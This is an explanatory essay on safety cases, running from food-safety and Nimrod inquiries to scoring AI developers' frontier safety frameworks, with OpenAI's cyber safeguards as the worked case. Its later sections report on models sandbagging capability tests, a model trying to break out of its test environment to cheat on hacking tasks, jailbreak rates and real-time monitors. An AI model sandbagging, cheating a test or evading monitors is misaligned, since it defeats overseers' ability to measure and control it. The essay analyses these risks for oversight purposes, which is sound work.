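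Cooking kills the bacterium, but the meat can pick it up again afterwards. barfblog's *The Butcher of Wales* (2008) reports that the business used the same machine to vacuum-pack raw and cooked meat. Nobody could have detected this danger from the cooking temperatures, even if the records were complete and every reading was satisfactory. The danger was already known, because Hugh Pennington, the microbiologist who led the public inquiry in Wales, had investigated a Scottish butcher's outbreak in 1996 and recommended separate equipment and staff for raw and cooked meat.

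Pennington found serious, repeated breaches of food safety rules at Tudor's premises. According to FarmingUK's *United Kingdom inquiry into E. coli case in Wales*, he also found that Tudor had falsified important records, and the inquiry heard that Tudor had lied to inspectors. Pennington put the responsibility squarely on the butcher, but he criticised the council's inspectors for missing clues and fundamental flaws in the HACCP plan. He thought the existing rules should have been enough to prevent the outbreak.

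The hearings showed how an inspection could miss a false claim. Tudor told an officer that his staff had food hygiene certificates, and the officer admitted to the inquiry that she had not checked. Tudor later admitted that he had never trained the staff. barfblog's *E.coli butcher*, which relays a local newspaper's account, adds that another officer had been in the job only a few months when he became responsible for supervising the business.

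In this case the link was broken in two places. An inspector could have found the flaws in the plan on paper by following cooked meat through each step and asking how the business kept it away from raw meat, which is the first question, about naming a control. The false records relate to the third question, about status, but an inspector who relied on Tudor's answer would not have discovered that they were false. That required evidence Tudor had not written himself. The inspector could have asked to see the certificates and checked them with whoever issued them, questioned the staff in private, and watched what went into the packing machine during a working day.

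Auditors in other industries have had the same difficulty. Cullen, who also led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, heard from a former railway inspector that safety audits tended "to chase paper trails" without checking what was happening in practice. The inspector thought this might be due partly to the auditors' lack of skill and partly to a belief that they only had to check compliance with the accepted safety case. Few asked whether the safety case itself was adequate.

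The abattoir that supplied Tudor had the opposite problem: its records were accurate but had no effect. London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance* recounts that an unannounced inspection in 1994 gave the abattoir 11 out of 100 for hygiene, the lowest score ever recorded in Britain. Anything below 66 was unacceptable. Someone recommended closure, but the abattoir stayed open. When the same inspector returned in April 2005, he found remarkably similar problems, and the outbreak began five months later. The fourth question, whether a control is binding, would have exposed this failure, because an assessor would have had to open the 1994 report and ask what the authorities had done about it.

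### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

The people who prepared the Nimrod safety case expected to find the aircraft safe. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that safety cases encourage this mistake. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) describes her as probably the best-known critic of the method and puts confirmation bias first among the problems she identifies. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one has already reached.

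V-101 illustrates her argument. An engineer asked to show that the vessel is safe will collect the passed tests of the alarm, trip and relief valve. An engineer asked to find a way for the vessel to burst is more likely to notice that the alarm and trip share a sensor, even if both engineers are honest and competent.

The bias may also spread to the regulator. In the mailing-list thread *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), the safety researcher Andrew Rae summarises Leveson's concern that regulators adopt the mindset of the people presenting the evidence instead of challenging it. An assessor who reads several hundred pages of argument for one conclusion has to make an effort to imagine that the conclusion is wrong. Leveson's *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2016) stresses that certification regimes differ greatly in the evidence they require and how they reach decisions,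 so a safety case is only one option for a regulator.

Other writers support her. In *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, Hobbs (2015) reports that researchers have found it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case without this bias. Haddon-Cave reached a similar view from his own investigation. He listed "self-fulfilling prophesies" among the common faults of military safety cases, because the people writing them argued that the equipment was safe when they should have been asking what might make it unsafe. He was also wary of Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim such as "the system is safe" into smaller claims, each with its evidence. He had seen diagrams several yards long and thought their complexity gave people false comfort.

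Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist at Bielefeld University, replied to Rae by asking why, if confirmation bias is such a serious problem, the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs for the US regulator don't suffer from it. Another message on the same list, *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, mentions companies that presented the same arguments for the same equipment both in civil aviation and under safety case regimes. Its author had seen no systematic difference in how assessors approached them, but accepted that badly written rules can create a bias of their own, and gave the example of a standard with weak requirements for reusing software that is "proven in use".

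These replies rest on professional experience, which is only modest evidence that the bias is absent, because an assessor's colleagues might share it and not notice it. Civil aviation's record might also owe more to its operating conditions than to an absence of bias among its engineers. According to the *Manual of Air System Safety Cases*, published by the Military Aviation Authority, the regulator set up after the Nimrod Review, aircraft manufacturers, maintenance organisations and airlines each make their own safety argument, and this works because commercial flying takes place in stable and well-understood conditions.

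The Anacortes refinery is a more useful comparison because it had no safety case, yet its staff still assumed that the steel was in good condition unless someone could prove otherwise. Abolishing safety cases would not have removed that assumption. Leveson could answer that a safety case makes the habit worse by giving people a formal reason to defend their conclusion. One refinery cannot settle the matter, but it suggests that much of the problem comes from who has to prove what.

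Sources also disagree about what the Nimrod accident shows. MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* uses it as an example of a "Paperwork Culture", in which employees write elaborate arguments for safety and spend little time making the system safe. It adds that the accident report cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the loss. Haddon-Cave said in a speech that safety cases had become "positively dangerous" in parts of the military, but he also called them "invaluable", and in the Review he recommended that the ministry keep them. He blamed how people had prepared the Nimrod safety case.

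His remedy was to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", shorten them and have the services write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the equipment. John McDermid and Tim Kelly, safety researchers at the University of York, had advised that a safety case should argue that "the risks are controlled", not that "the system is safe", and should show where more work is needed. The wording matters because 30 years of flying could have supported a claim that the Nimrod was safe, but a claim that hazard H73 was controlled would have required a control.

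Kelly separately described seven traps for authors. In one, which closely matches the Nimrod case, a diagram contains the claim that all identified hazards "have been acceptably mitigated" and refers the reader to the hazard log, where the position is less straightforward. Another trap is having people who can build an argument but nobody able to attack it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors includes an appendix on the Nimrod shortcomings and traps.

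The four questions offer some protection against confirmation bias, because each requires the assessor to look for something specific that may be missing. But an assessor who expects a site to be safe may still accept a weak answer, and one who chooses which hazards to trace may choose those the operator has documented best.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

Leveson's critics and supporters disagree partly because very little research has measured the effect of safety cases on accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who study safety cases, reviewed the debate. They note that proponents have claimed many benefits, while critics doubt that the work is worth its substantial cost or think that it does harm. They reject some criticisms, such as the belief that engineers only ever write a safety case at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible.

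The main defence of safety cases is that nobody has established whether most safety activities are effective and worth the time and money. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to replace safety cases with another untested method. It is less useful to a regulator deciding whether to require them, because engineers could spend the time testing valves instead.

Existing research addresses narrower questions. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) examined practitioners' views of safety cases for software and reports finding little earlier research on the subject. It lists four criticisms from the literature: a lack of guidance on how to construct an effective argument, confirmation bias, dependence on local regulatory culture, and difficulty in expressing uncertainty. A study of opinions can help explain how people use safety cases and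 where they struggle, but it cannot show whether safety cases reduce deaths, since a practitioner may find a document useful even if it misses the hazard that matters.

The last of those criticisms led some researchers to propose formulas for calculating how confident a reader should be in a safety argument. An engineer gives each piece of evidence a number, and the formula combines these numbers into a degree of confidence in the overall claim. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by researchers at NASA, reviewed these proposals. The NASA researchers knew of little evidence that any of the techniques would give trustworthy results when working engineers used them. Proponents usually offered a single worked example with a plausible answer and did not test their technique in controlled experiments or against past cases.

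Checking whether a formula's answer looks plausible is a weak test of the formula. Suppose a formula gives 95% confidence in the safety of V-101. That number may look sensible to someone who has not noticed the shared sensor, and just as sensible after the team has fitted a second one. A better test would apply the formula to old safety cases with known outcomes, including some like the Nimrod's, and check whether it gives lower scores to the ones that failed, without using the outcomes as input.

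Measuring the effect on accidents is harder still, partly because major accidents are rare. The following figures are invented, but they show the size of the problem. Imagine 100 offshore installations, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of a major accident every year. Over 20 years, the expected number of accidents is:

100 × 0.001 × 20 = 2

Suppose that safety cases halve the risk, so that the expected number of accidents falls to 1. If accidents occur independently, the chance of seeing at most one in those 20 years is about 74%, compared with about 41% without safety cases. Seeing at most one accident would therefore be only weak evidence that safety cases work. There would also be a 26% chance of two or more accidents despite the halved risk, which critics might take as proof of failure.

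Before-and-after comparisons are also hard to interpret because governments seldom introduce safety cases alone. Britain introduced them offshore after the Piper Alpha disaster, along with the rest of Cullen's recommendations. If accidents then became less common, it would be hard to separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of the other changes, newer equipment and the memory of the disaster.

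Accident inquiries provide more detail, but they examine failures, so they can't show how often the method succeeds. There is no public inquiry when an engineer finds a hot duct in time to prevent a fire. After studying the evidence closely, Haddon-Cave judged that a good safety case would have saved XV230. That judgement concerns what a safety case could have done for one aircraft and doesn't establish what safety cases usually do.

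The stronger arguments for safety cases are about responsibility. The Military Aviation Authority notes that detailed rules tended to follow accidents and could not keep up with new technology. A safety case regime makes the operator, who understands the equipment best, identify the risks and explain how it manages them. Cullen wanted operators to show themselves, as well as the regulator, that their activities were safe. This reasoning is persuasive where operators do the thinking, but BAE Systems, the project team and QinetiQ each left it to someone else.

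The faults that Haddon-Cave found have also been difficult to correct. In a speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he said that the government had accepted almost all of his recommendations and praised the new regulator's progress. Yet the Military Aviation Authority's own manual, written several years later, reports that safety cases were "all too often" just a store of evidence, with no coherent thread connecting it to the argument. The Authority's audits found that people poorly understood what a robust safety case involved, especially when bringing new equipment into service.

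Researchers could learn more by studying the condition of controls, which they can observe far more often than accidents. Key Programme 3 did something like this offshore, but HSE had no comparison group without safety cases. A regulator introducing safety cases in stages could create one by choosing at random which sites went first, then having inspectors test the same sample of critical controls at every site. If the first group had fewer failed or overdue tests after two years, that would be reasonable evidence that writing the safety case had improved the controls. Finding out whether it had also prevented accidents would take much longer.

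## Adapting the four questions to AI safety frameworks

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counted at least 12 companies with an AI safety framework (a published policy on severe risks) in November 2025, more than double the number at the start of that year. The hazards in these frameworks are less familiar than a burst gas vessel. For example, a criminal group might use a model to break into a power company's network, or a model might work against the people who run it. A reader can still ask the four questions about each hazard after translating the terms.

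| In industry | In AI | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | Risk category, or a threat scenario within it | A category such as "cyber" covers scenarios that need different protection |
| Control measure | Safeguard, such as a filter that blocks harmful answers | A safeguard may work in one scenario and be useless in another |
| Performance standard | Required strength of the safeguard, with a test | Attackers can change their methods after the test |
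| Hazard log | System card or risk report | The document describes one moment, whereas a log follows a control for years |
| Binding control | Firm commitment with a stated consequence, or a legal duty | A developer can rewrite its own commitment |

Risk categories are usually too broad to trace to a safeguard, as "overpressure" was for V-101. A threat scenario is closer to a hazard log entry because it states who the attacker is, what help they need from the model, how the attack proceeds and what harm follows. For example, a developer's filter that blocks requests for help with hacking may stop a customer, but it won't stop a thief who copies the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and runs the model without the filter. Weight theft therefore needs a separate entry, with computer security as the safeguard.

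### Where the translation strains

An offshore operator starts from a hazard and looks for controls, whereas AI developers usually start from a capability threshold, a level of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Industry also uses thresholds. For example, the US process safety rule applies only to sites with large quantities of certain chemicals. A site manager can weigh the chemicals, but a developer has to estimate a model's ability from tests, and users may later get the model to do things the testers could not. Tests therefore give a lower bound on ability, as Collman, Rogero and Brewer point out in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, an essay in a series from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A developer that treats the result as an upper bound may never apply a safeguard described in its framework.

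Attackers also adapt, which gas does not. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' own figures for models released up to July 2025 show that skilled attackers could get past safeguards about half the time if they had ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would succeed about 7% of the time:

1 − 0.5^(1/10) ≈ 0.067

At that rate, an attacker with 50 attempts would succeed about 97% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because attackers learn from each failure and share what works. A pass mark for a safeguard therefore has to include how much effort the testers made. A result from last year may also no longer hold, even if the safeguard is unchanged.

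AI safeguards lack the long service records that relief valves have. Bengio and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence partly to the speed of development, which leaves little time to study safeguards in realistic conditions. Developers respond by layering safeguards, such as training a model to refuse harmful requests, filtering its answers and monitoring its use. As with the alarm and trip on V-101, the layers must not share a weakness. If refusal training and a filter each miss 1 harmful request in 10, together they would miss 1 in 100 if their failures were independent, but could miss close to 1 in 10 if the same disguised wording defeats both.

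Sometimes the model is itself the source of danger. Collman and colleagues expect highly capable models to be able to "sandbag", meaning to perform badly on purpose in a test of dangerous abilities, which a relief valve cannot do. A good result could therefore mean either that the model lacks those abilities or that it is hiding them. An AI safety case, which applies the industrial method to a model, would have to include the developer's reason for believing that the model was not hiding anything.

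A safety case also covers a stated setting, which a general-purpose model hardly has. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that such a model's abilities depend on how people prompt it and which tools they connect to it, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. The problem is greatest when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, because the developer cannot promise to keep safeguards in place on copies it no longer controls. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 100 training examples restored knowledge that developers had tried to remove from models released this way.

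### Pairing each risk with a control

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose a way to tie safeguards to risks despite these difficulties, drawing on methods from aviation and nuclear power. They work for SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk management.

The developer first sets a risk tolerance, the most risk it is willing to accept. It then chooses a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of danger such as the model's score on hacking tasks, and a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well a safeguard works. Each indicator has a threshold. If the model reaches the risk threshold, the safeguard must reach the control threshold. Choosing any two of the tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determines the third.

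Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose that a developer will accept 0.01 serious cyberattacks a year with its model's help, or one in a hundred years. It estimates that a model at the risk threshold would contribute to 0.5 attacks a year without a safeguard. The safeguard may therefore let through at most:

0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02, or 2%

If a more capable model would contribute to 2 attacks a year, the limit falls to 0.5%. A developer whose best safeguard lets through 2% must then hold back the model or openly accept more risk. Campos and colleagues say developers are usually in this position because they have few safeguards against the most serious risks and can mainly vary how capable their models are.

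The calculation resembles the one that set the standard for the trip in Beedle's example. Its weak point is the figure of 0.5, which nobody can look up. Campos and colleagues suggest structured expert surveys combined with test results. For example, experts might say which security task a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's chance of planting malware in a large company by 10 percentage points. Their answers would still be opinions, but other people could examine and dispute them. Developers could do much of this work before a model's final training run, so it would not delay the release.

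In principle, Campos and colleagues would have regulators set the tolerance. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, sets the limit for catastrophic failures at less than one in a billion flight hours. AI developers have no such figure. They set a tolerance implicitly whenever they decide that their safeguards are good enough, and outsiders cannot tell what it is.

### How twelve frameworks scored

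SaferAI has also used this proposal as a standard for judging what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, first published December 2025, since revised) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria derived from the proposal. Scores on each criterion ranged from 0% if the framework did not mention the subject to 100% for an exemplary treatment, and a phrase such as "we may consider" earned less than "we will". The study includes quotations and reasons for all 780 scores.

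| Part of the assessment | Median | Highest company score | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 34% (Anthropic) | 54% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it adopted the best provision any of the 12 had written for each criterion. No company's overall score comes close to that, and Cohere's is the lowest, at 8%.

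Risk treatment is the part closest to the four questions, because it concerns safeguards. Scores for preventing model theft, where companies could borrow from ordinary computer security, ranged from 0% to 74%. The highest score for safeguards against misuse by customers was 40%. Scores were lowest for protection against a model that escapes its developer's control, with a median of 6%. On this risk, Stelling and colleagues found that companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

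They found no company that had proved that its safeguards met its own thresholds. Under risk analysis, they also looked for numerical standards for safeguards against misuse, such as a requirement that fewer than 1% of attempts to bypass a safeguard succeed. No company scored above 10% on this criterion. Many safeguards would therefore fail the second question, although a standard can be testable without being a percentage.

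The authors disclose a conflict of interest. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%. The method creates a second conflict, because Campos, Papadatos and Murray helped to write both the proposal and the assessment, so a company loses marks for departing from SaferAI's idea of good practice. Murray also belongs to the writing group of Bengio and colleagues, and Papadatos is an author of Ziosi and colleagues. Agreement among these sources is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. Readers who distrust a score can check it against the published quotations.

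The scores also cover only what companies wrote, not what they did, and a company can score well for having a threshold even if it is far too high. They go out of date quickly. Stelling and colleagues assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. Rankings also depend on what the assessor chooses to measure. Stelling and colleagues put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, by 21% to 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

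### Whether industrial methods suit AI

The argument for borrowing from other industries is that much of risk management does not depend on the technology. Someone has to identify what could go wrong, decide how much risk is acceptable, choose safeguards and check them. Campos and colleagues cite a review of established practice that found much the same steps in most industries. They object that AI developers mostly ignored this literature in their first frameworks and did not explain why.

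The opposing argument is that industrial methods assume knowledge that AI developers lack. Industry gained much of this knowledge from accidents, as British offshore operators did from Piper Alpha. Stelling and colleagues accept that learning from accidents may not work for AI, because some harms could be global or irreversible and new abilities can appear before anyone has built a safeguard. Ziosi and colleagues add that most AI standards predate general-purpose models and that experts have not reached a stable consensus on the science.

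Collman and colleagues draw a harsher conclusion from the same comparison. They compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who has to avoid the mines they can detect, get better at detecting mines, and avoid the ones they can't yet detect. In five frameworks dated between December 2023 and March 2025, they found some effort at the first task, less at the second and almost none at the third. In their view, guarding against each known risk, however well, is not enough to justify continuing. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop if it exceeds the benefits.

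Such an estimate seems very hard to check. The NASA researchers who reviewed formulas for confidence in safety arguments found little evidence that the formulas gave trustworthy answers, and a figure for unknown dangers would be even harder to test. Collman and colleagues reply that even a guess is useful if the developer publishes it, because critics can then attack the reasoning and the developer can update the number. That is a good reason to publish estimates, but a weaker reason to rely on them when deciding that a model is safe.

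Judging by the SaferAI scores, some methods seem to transfer more easily than others. Taken together, the best provisions on governance, such as risk committees and outside audits, score 75%, against 39% for risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that companies have good models for governance but have not adopted them, while the methods for risk analysis may not exist yet. Some of the best provisions come from companies outside the leading five, which may find it easy to promise measures they will seldom have to carry out.

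Answering the four questions requires less than a full industrial risk analysis. A reader can check whether a developer has named a safeguard, set a pass mark, published a result and accepted a duty without knowing a failure rate, and a developer can do all four without a settled science of AI. The developer may set the wrong pass mark, but outsiders can dispute it once they can see it.

### Rules for scoring a framework

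The following rules are strict about wording so that two people who score the same framework reach the same answers, or can at least find out why they differ.

1. List every hazard that the framework names. Split a category if its scenarios need different safeguards. Keep a separate list of serious hazards that the framework leaves out.
2. Answer yes to the first question if the developer commits to a safeguard that a reader could identify. "Our mitigations may include a filter" is a no.
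3. Answer yes to the second if the developer states a result that the safeguard could fail to achieve, and a way to test it. The result can be a number, or a condition such as "an outside team with one stolen staff password cannot copy the weights".
4. Answer yes to the third if a dated document gives the result for the model and safeguard now in use. A plan is a no, and so is a result for an earlier model.
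5. Answer yes to the fourth if the developer or the law requires the safeguard to stay in place and states what follows if it does not. Record which of the two imposes the duty, since a company can change its own policy more easily than a law.
6. Pass the hazard only if all four answers are yes for the same safeguard.
7. If none of the developer's models has reached the capability threshold, mark the third question "not yet due" and report the hazard separately. The developer can still specify the safeguard in advance.
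8. Record missing evidence as "not shown" and count it as a no. The developer may have the evidence, but a reader cannot credit what it has not published.

Applying the fifth rule takes some judgement about exceptions. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measured risk relative to competitors or let competitors' conduct affect their own safeguards. If a developer may drop a safeguard because a rival released a similar model without one, the answer is no, even if the rest of the clause is firm. An exception is acceptable if outsiders can check when it applies and the developer states what will replace the safeguard. The rule that lets a second operator stand in for the alarm on V-101 for 24 hours meets both conditions.

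Here are two invented clauses about the same hazard, a customer who uses a model to plan a cyberattack:

> We will apply appropriate mitigations to models that pose a serious cyber risk.

> If a model reaches our cyber threshold, we will not deploy it until our misuse filter passes a test by an outside team. The team will have 200 hours to try 500 prohibited requests. The filter passes if the team gets usable answers to no more than 10 requests and the filter blocks the rest. We will repeat the test every three months. If the filter fails or a test is overdue, we will suspend public access until the filter passes.

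| Question | First clause | Second clause |
|---|---|---|
| Has the developer named a specific safeguard? | No, "appropriate mitigations" could be anything | Yes, the misuse filter |
| Has it stated the required performance? | No | Yes, at most 10 usable answers from 500 requests in 200 hours |
| Has it recorded the present status? | No | Not in the clause, so the reader has to look in the system card |
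| Is the safeguard binding? | No, the developer decides what is appropriate | Yes, by the developer's own policy, with suspension as the consequence |

The first clause fails, even if the developer has an excellent filter, because adding a warning message would also comply. The second clause passes only if there is a matching record, such as a system card stating that the filter on the current model passed on 3 August 2026 with 6 usable answers. Without this record, a reader cannot tell whether the developer ran the test it promised.

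As with the relief valve, passing the test does not show that the filter is good enough. The limit of 10 in 500 is 2%, the same figure as in the earlier calculation, but that calculation concerned attacks rather than individual requests. An attacker whose first request fails can send another, so a filter that blocks 98% of requests may stop far fewer than 98% of attackers. A specialist would have to judge whether the limit is low enough.

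### Why an average would mislead

A hypothetical framework names 10 hazards, all from models that have already reached the relevant thresholds. The assessor asks the four questions in order and drops a hazard the first time the answer for it is no.

| Question | Hazards still in | Hazards that drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Is a specific safeguard named? | 8 of 10 | 2 uncontrolled hazards |
| Is there a testable standard? | 5 of those 8 | 3 with an untestable safeguard |
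| Is the status recorded? | 3 of those 5 | 2 with an unverified safeguard |
| Is there a binding duty? | 2 of those 3 | 1 with an optional safeguard |

Two hazards pass, or 20%. If the assessor instead averaged the answers, counting every question after a no as another no, the framework would score:

(8 + 5 + 3 + 2) ÷ 40 = 45%

The higher figure includes credit for safeguards that nobody can rely on. Three of the hazards have a named safeguard with no pass mark, and the average counts each of these hazards as a quarter protected, even though the safeguard does not make people a quarter safer.

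Averages can also hide a large difference between two companies. Suppose one company's framework names a safeguard and a standard for all 10 hazards, but records no results and accepts no duties. Another company's framework has four yes answers for 5 of its 10 hazards and none for the rest. Both average 50%, but only the second company has a recorded, binding safeguard for any of its hazards, and it has one for half of them.

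The same thing can happen in a real assessment. For protection against theft, Stelling and colleagues gave Microsoft 75% for how precisely it defined its measures and 10% for evidence that they were sufficient. With weights of 60% and 40%, the combined score is 49%:

(0.6 × 75%) + (0.4 × 10%) = 49%

A reader who sees only the 49% might assume that the measures were half proven. The published breakdown prevents this mistake, but people tend to repeat the headline figure without it.

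Averages still suit Stelling and colleagues' purpose of comparing companies across the whole of risk management and tracking them over time. Partial credit shows gradual improvement that a pass-or-fail count would miss. If a company adds a standard and a test result for every hazard but no binding duty, it has made progress, yet none of its hazards would pass all four questions. An assessor should therefore publish the number of hazards that remain after each question as well as the final count, and name the hazards, since those that pass may be the least serious.

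Testing the link between hazards and safeguards also uses system cards, which the SaferAI study did not score. Stelling and colleagues excluded them because they vary in depth and scoring them could favour companies that publish a lot. This made the comparison of commitments fairer, but the researchers could not establish whether a promised safeguard was in place. An assessor who follows one hazard from the framework to the system card can find that a promised safeguard has no reported result, or that the company reported a result for a safeguard it never promised to keep. The company can also use each gap to decide what to fix. For example, an untestable safeguard needs a pass mark before more testing will help.

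The SaferAI scores remain the better guide to matters the four questions do not cover, such as who can overrule a chief executive or how a company looks for new dangers. Nine of the 12 companies scored zero for processes to identify unknown risks. Collman and colleagues worry most about this gap, and tracing named hazards cannot close it. A framework could pass on all 10 of its hazards and still omit an eleventh, which the assessor's separate list of omissions will include only if the assessor has thought of it.

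## What the published frameworks tie to each risk

Developers revise their frameworks often, so an assessor must first find the right version. The oldest current text is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated 15 April 2025. On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a companion, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) said at the time that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so a reader needs both.

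Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April 2026. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0. Versions 3.1 and 3.4, respectively, appear to be the ones in force in December 2026.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by the AI testing organisation METR, is a good overview of the field. It lists twelve developers' policies and compares their parts, starting with their capability thresholds. But it uses version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, which both companies have since replaced. The survey also addresses a different question from the four used here. It can show that a policy links a threshold to some mitigation without showing that anyone could identify or test the mitigation.

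### Cyber capability at OpenAI

Cyber capability is the most useful risk to trace in full because OpenAI has placed a released model, GPT-6 Astra, at the top of its two-level scale. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to cyberattacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

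OpenAI chooses in advance the test scores that suggest a model may have reached a level. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, then weighs the scores with other evidence. The governance framework uses almost the same definitions but calls the levels Tier 2 and Tier 3.

#### The required safeguards

At the High level, OpenAI requires security controls, safeguards against misuse before external release, and safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) before large-scale internal use. Each must meet a "High standard", and an appendix describes what that could involve.

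The appendix lists required practices for security, but only options for misuse and misaligned models. For security, OpenAI says it "will require the following practices". Staff must log in with multi-factor authentication from managed devices, on-call staff must watch for incidents around the clock, and outside auditors must check the controls regularly. For misuse, the options include training the model to refuse, monitoring requests, banning accounts and checking users' identities. For misaligned models, they include having another AI monitor the model's actions and limiting its access to the internet. OpenAI warns that neither set of options is a "definitive or comprehensive list" of what it will use.

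Cyber risk therefore needs at least three entries: theft of the model's weights, a customer's request for help with an attack, and an attack the model starts on its own initiative. OpenAI names controls for theft, but for the other two it selects the safeguards release by release. On a strict reading, the answer to the first question is yes only for theft.

OpenAI does have a procedure for selecting safeguards. For each way severe harm could occur, its staff must identify specific safeguards, a method of measuring how well each one works and an "efficacy threshold", or pass mark. They record most of this in a Safeguards Report for the Safety Advisory Group. Australian offshore operators also choose their own controls and standards, but a regulator reads the result and can reject it. OpenAI's report stays inside the company, and the published version can be a redacted summary.

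#### How strong the safeguards must be

The overall standard is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The appendix suggests ways to measure this, such as how often expert testers succeed with given resources, or how quickly staff fix a newly discovered jailbreak (a way of getting a model to do what it should refuse). It sets no required figure for any of these measures.

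*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review written when the 2025 version appeared, makes the same objection. It calls the new structure more sensible than the old one, but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because the sections on safeguards give little detail about the level of assurance. This criticism is right for misuse but too harsh for security, where an auditor can count a staff account without multi-factor authentication as a failure.

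The framework lists no safeguards for the Critical level. It requires OpenAI to "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

OpenAI's model Astra arrived before the company updated its framework. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. On 18 August, it promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework. OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026), which still links to the April 2025 announcement when it names the framework.

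On a generous reading, OpenAI's September post supplies the missing specification of a Critical standard. It requires safeguards to "robustly prevent" malicious users from using Astra to attack well-protected systems, and to quickly detect and contain harmful actions the model takes by itself. The post then describes refusal training, automated filters, stricter treatment of high-risk accounts and a monitor that can stop the model, and concludes that these sufficiently minimise the risk.

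On a strict reading, the post only describes what OpenAI did for one model. The safeguards for the next Critical model could be weaker, and nobody could use the post to show that they fell below a standard. By contrast, the performance standard for the trip on V-101 exists before the test and still applies after someone replaces the trip. The strict reading seems better on the second question, although the post names enough safeguards to answer the first question for Astra.

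#### Results without a pass mark

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. About 1 in 12 requests still got past the model's own refusals. OpenAI has other safeguards for requests the model doesn't refuse, including filters that run while the model is in use and later checks for abuse.

The post does not say how many requests should get past all the layers together. Suppose that the limit were 2%, as in the invented clause for a misuse filter. The remaining layers would then have to stop at least this share of the requests that the model failed to refuse:

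1 − (0.02 ÷ 0.085) ≈ 0.76, or 76%

A reader who knew the limit could ask whether the filters meet it on the same requests. Without the limit, a reader can't tell whether 91.5% is more than good enough or far too low.

The evidence on misaligned behaviour has a similar gap. OpenAI built a test in which the model faces very hard hacking tasks and could cheat by breaking into the surrounding systems. Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, without its production safeguards, and Astra never did. How reassuring that is depends on the number of tests. After 100 independent tests without an attempt, the true rate could still be about 3%:

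1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

This is the highest rate at which 100 tests would have at least a 5% chance of producing no attempts. It does not bound the rate in situations unlike the test.

#### The most exact rules are outside the framework

OpenAI's August post comes closer to a performance standard than anything in the framework. It requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools during evaluations or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Astra must be monitored whenever it uses tools. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If the activity looks like a breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are "expected to pause the activity" unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

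These rules have a time limit and a default action, like the entry for the alarm on V-101. An outsider with access to the logs could check whether the teams had followed them. The wording is softer than in the V-101 entry, because OpenAI "aims" to alert and "expects" a pause. The rules also set no limit on how much dangerous activity the monitor may miss, so a team could meet both deadlines while most of the activity went unnoticed.

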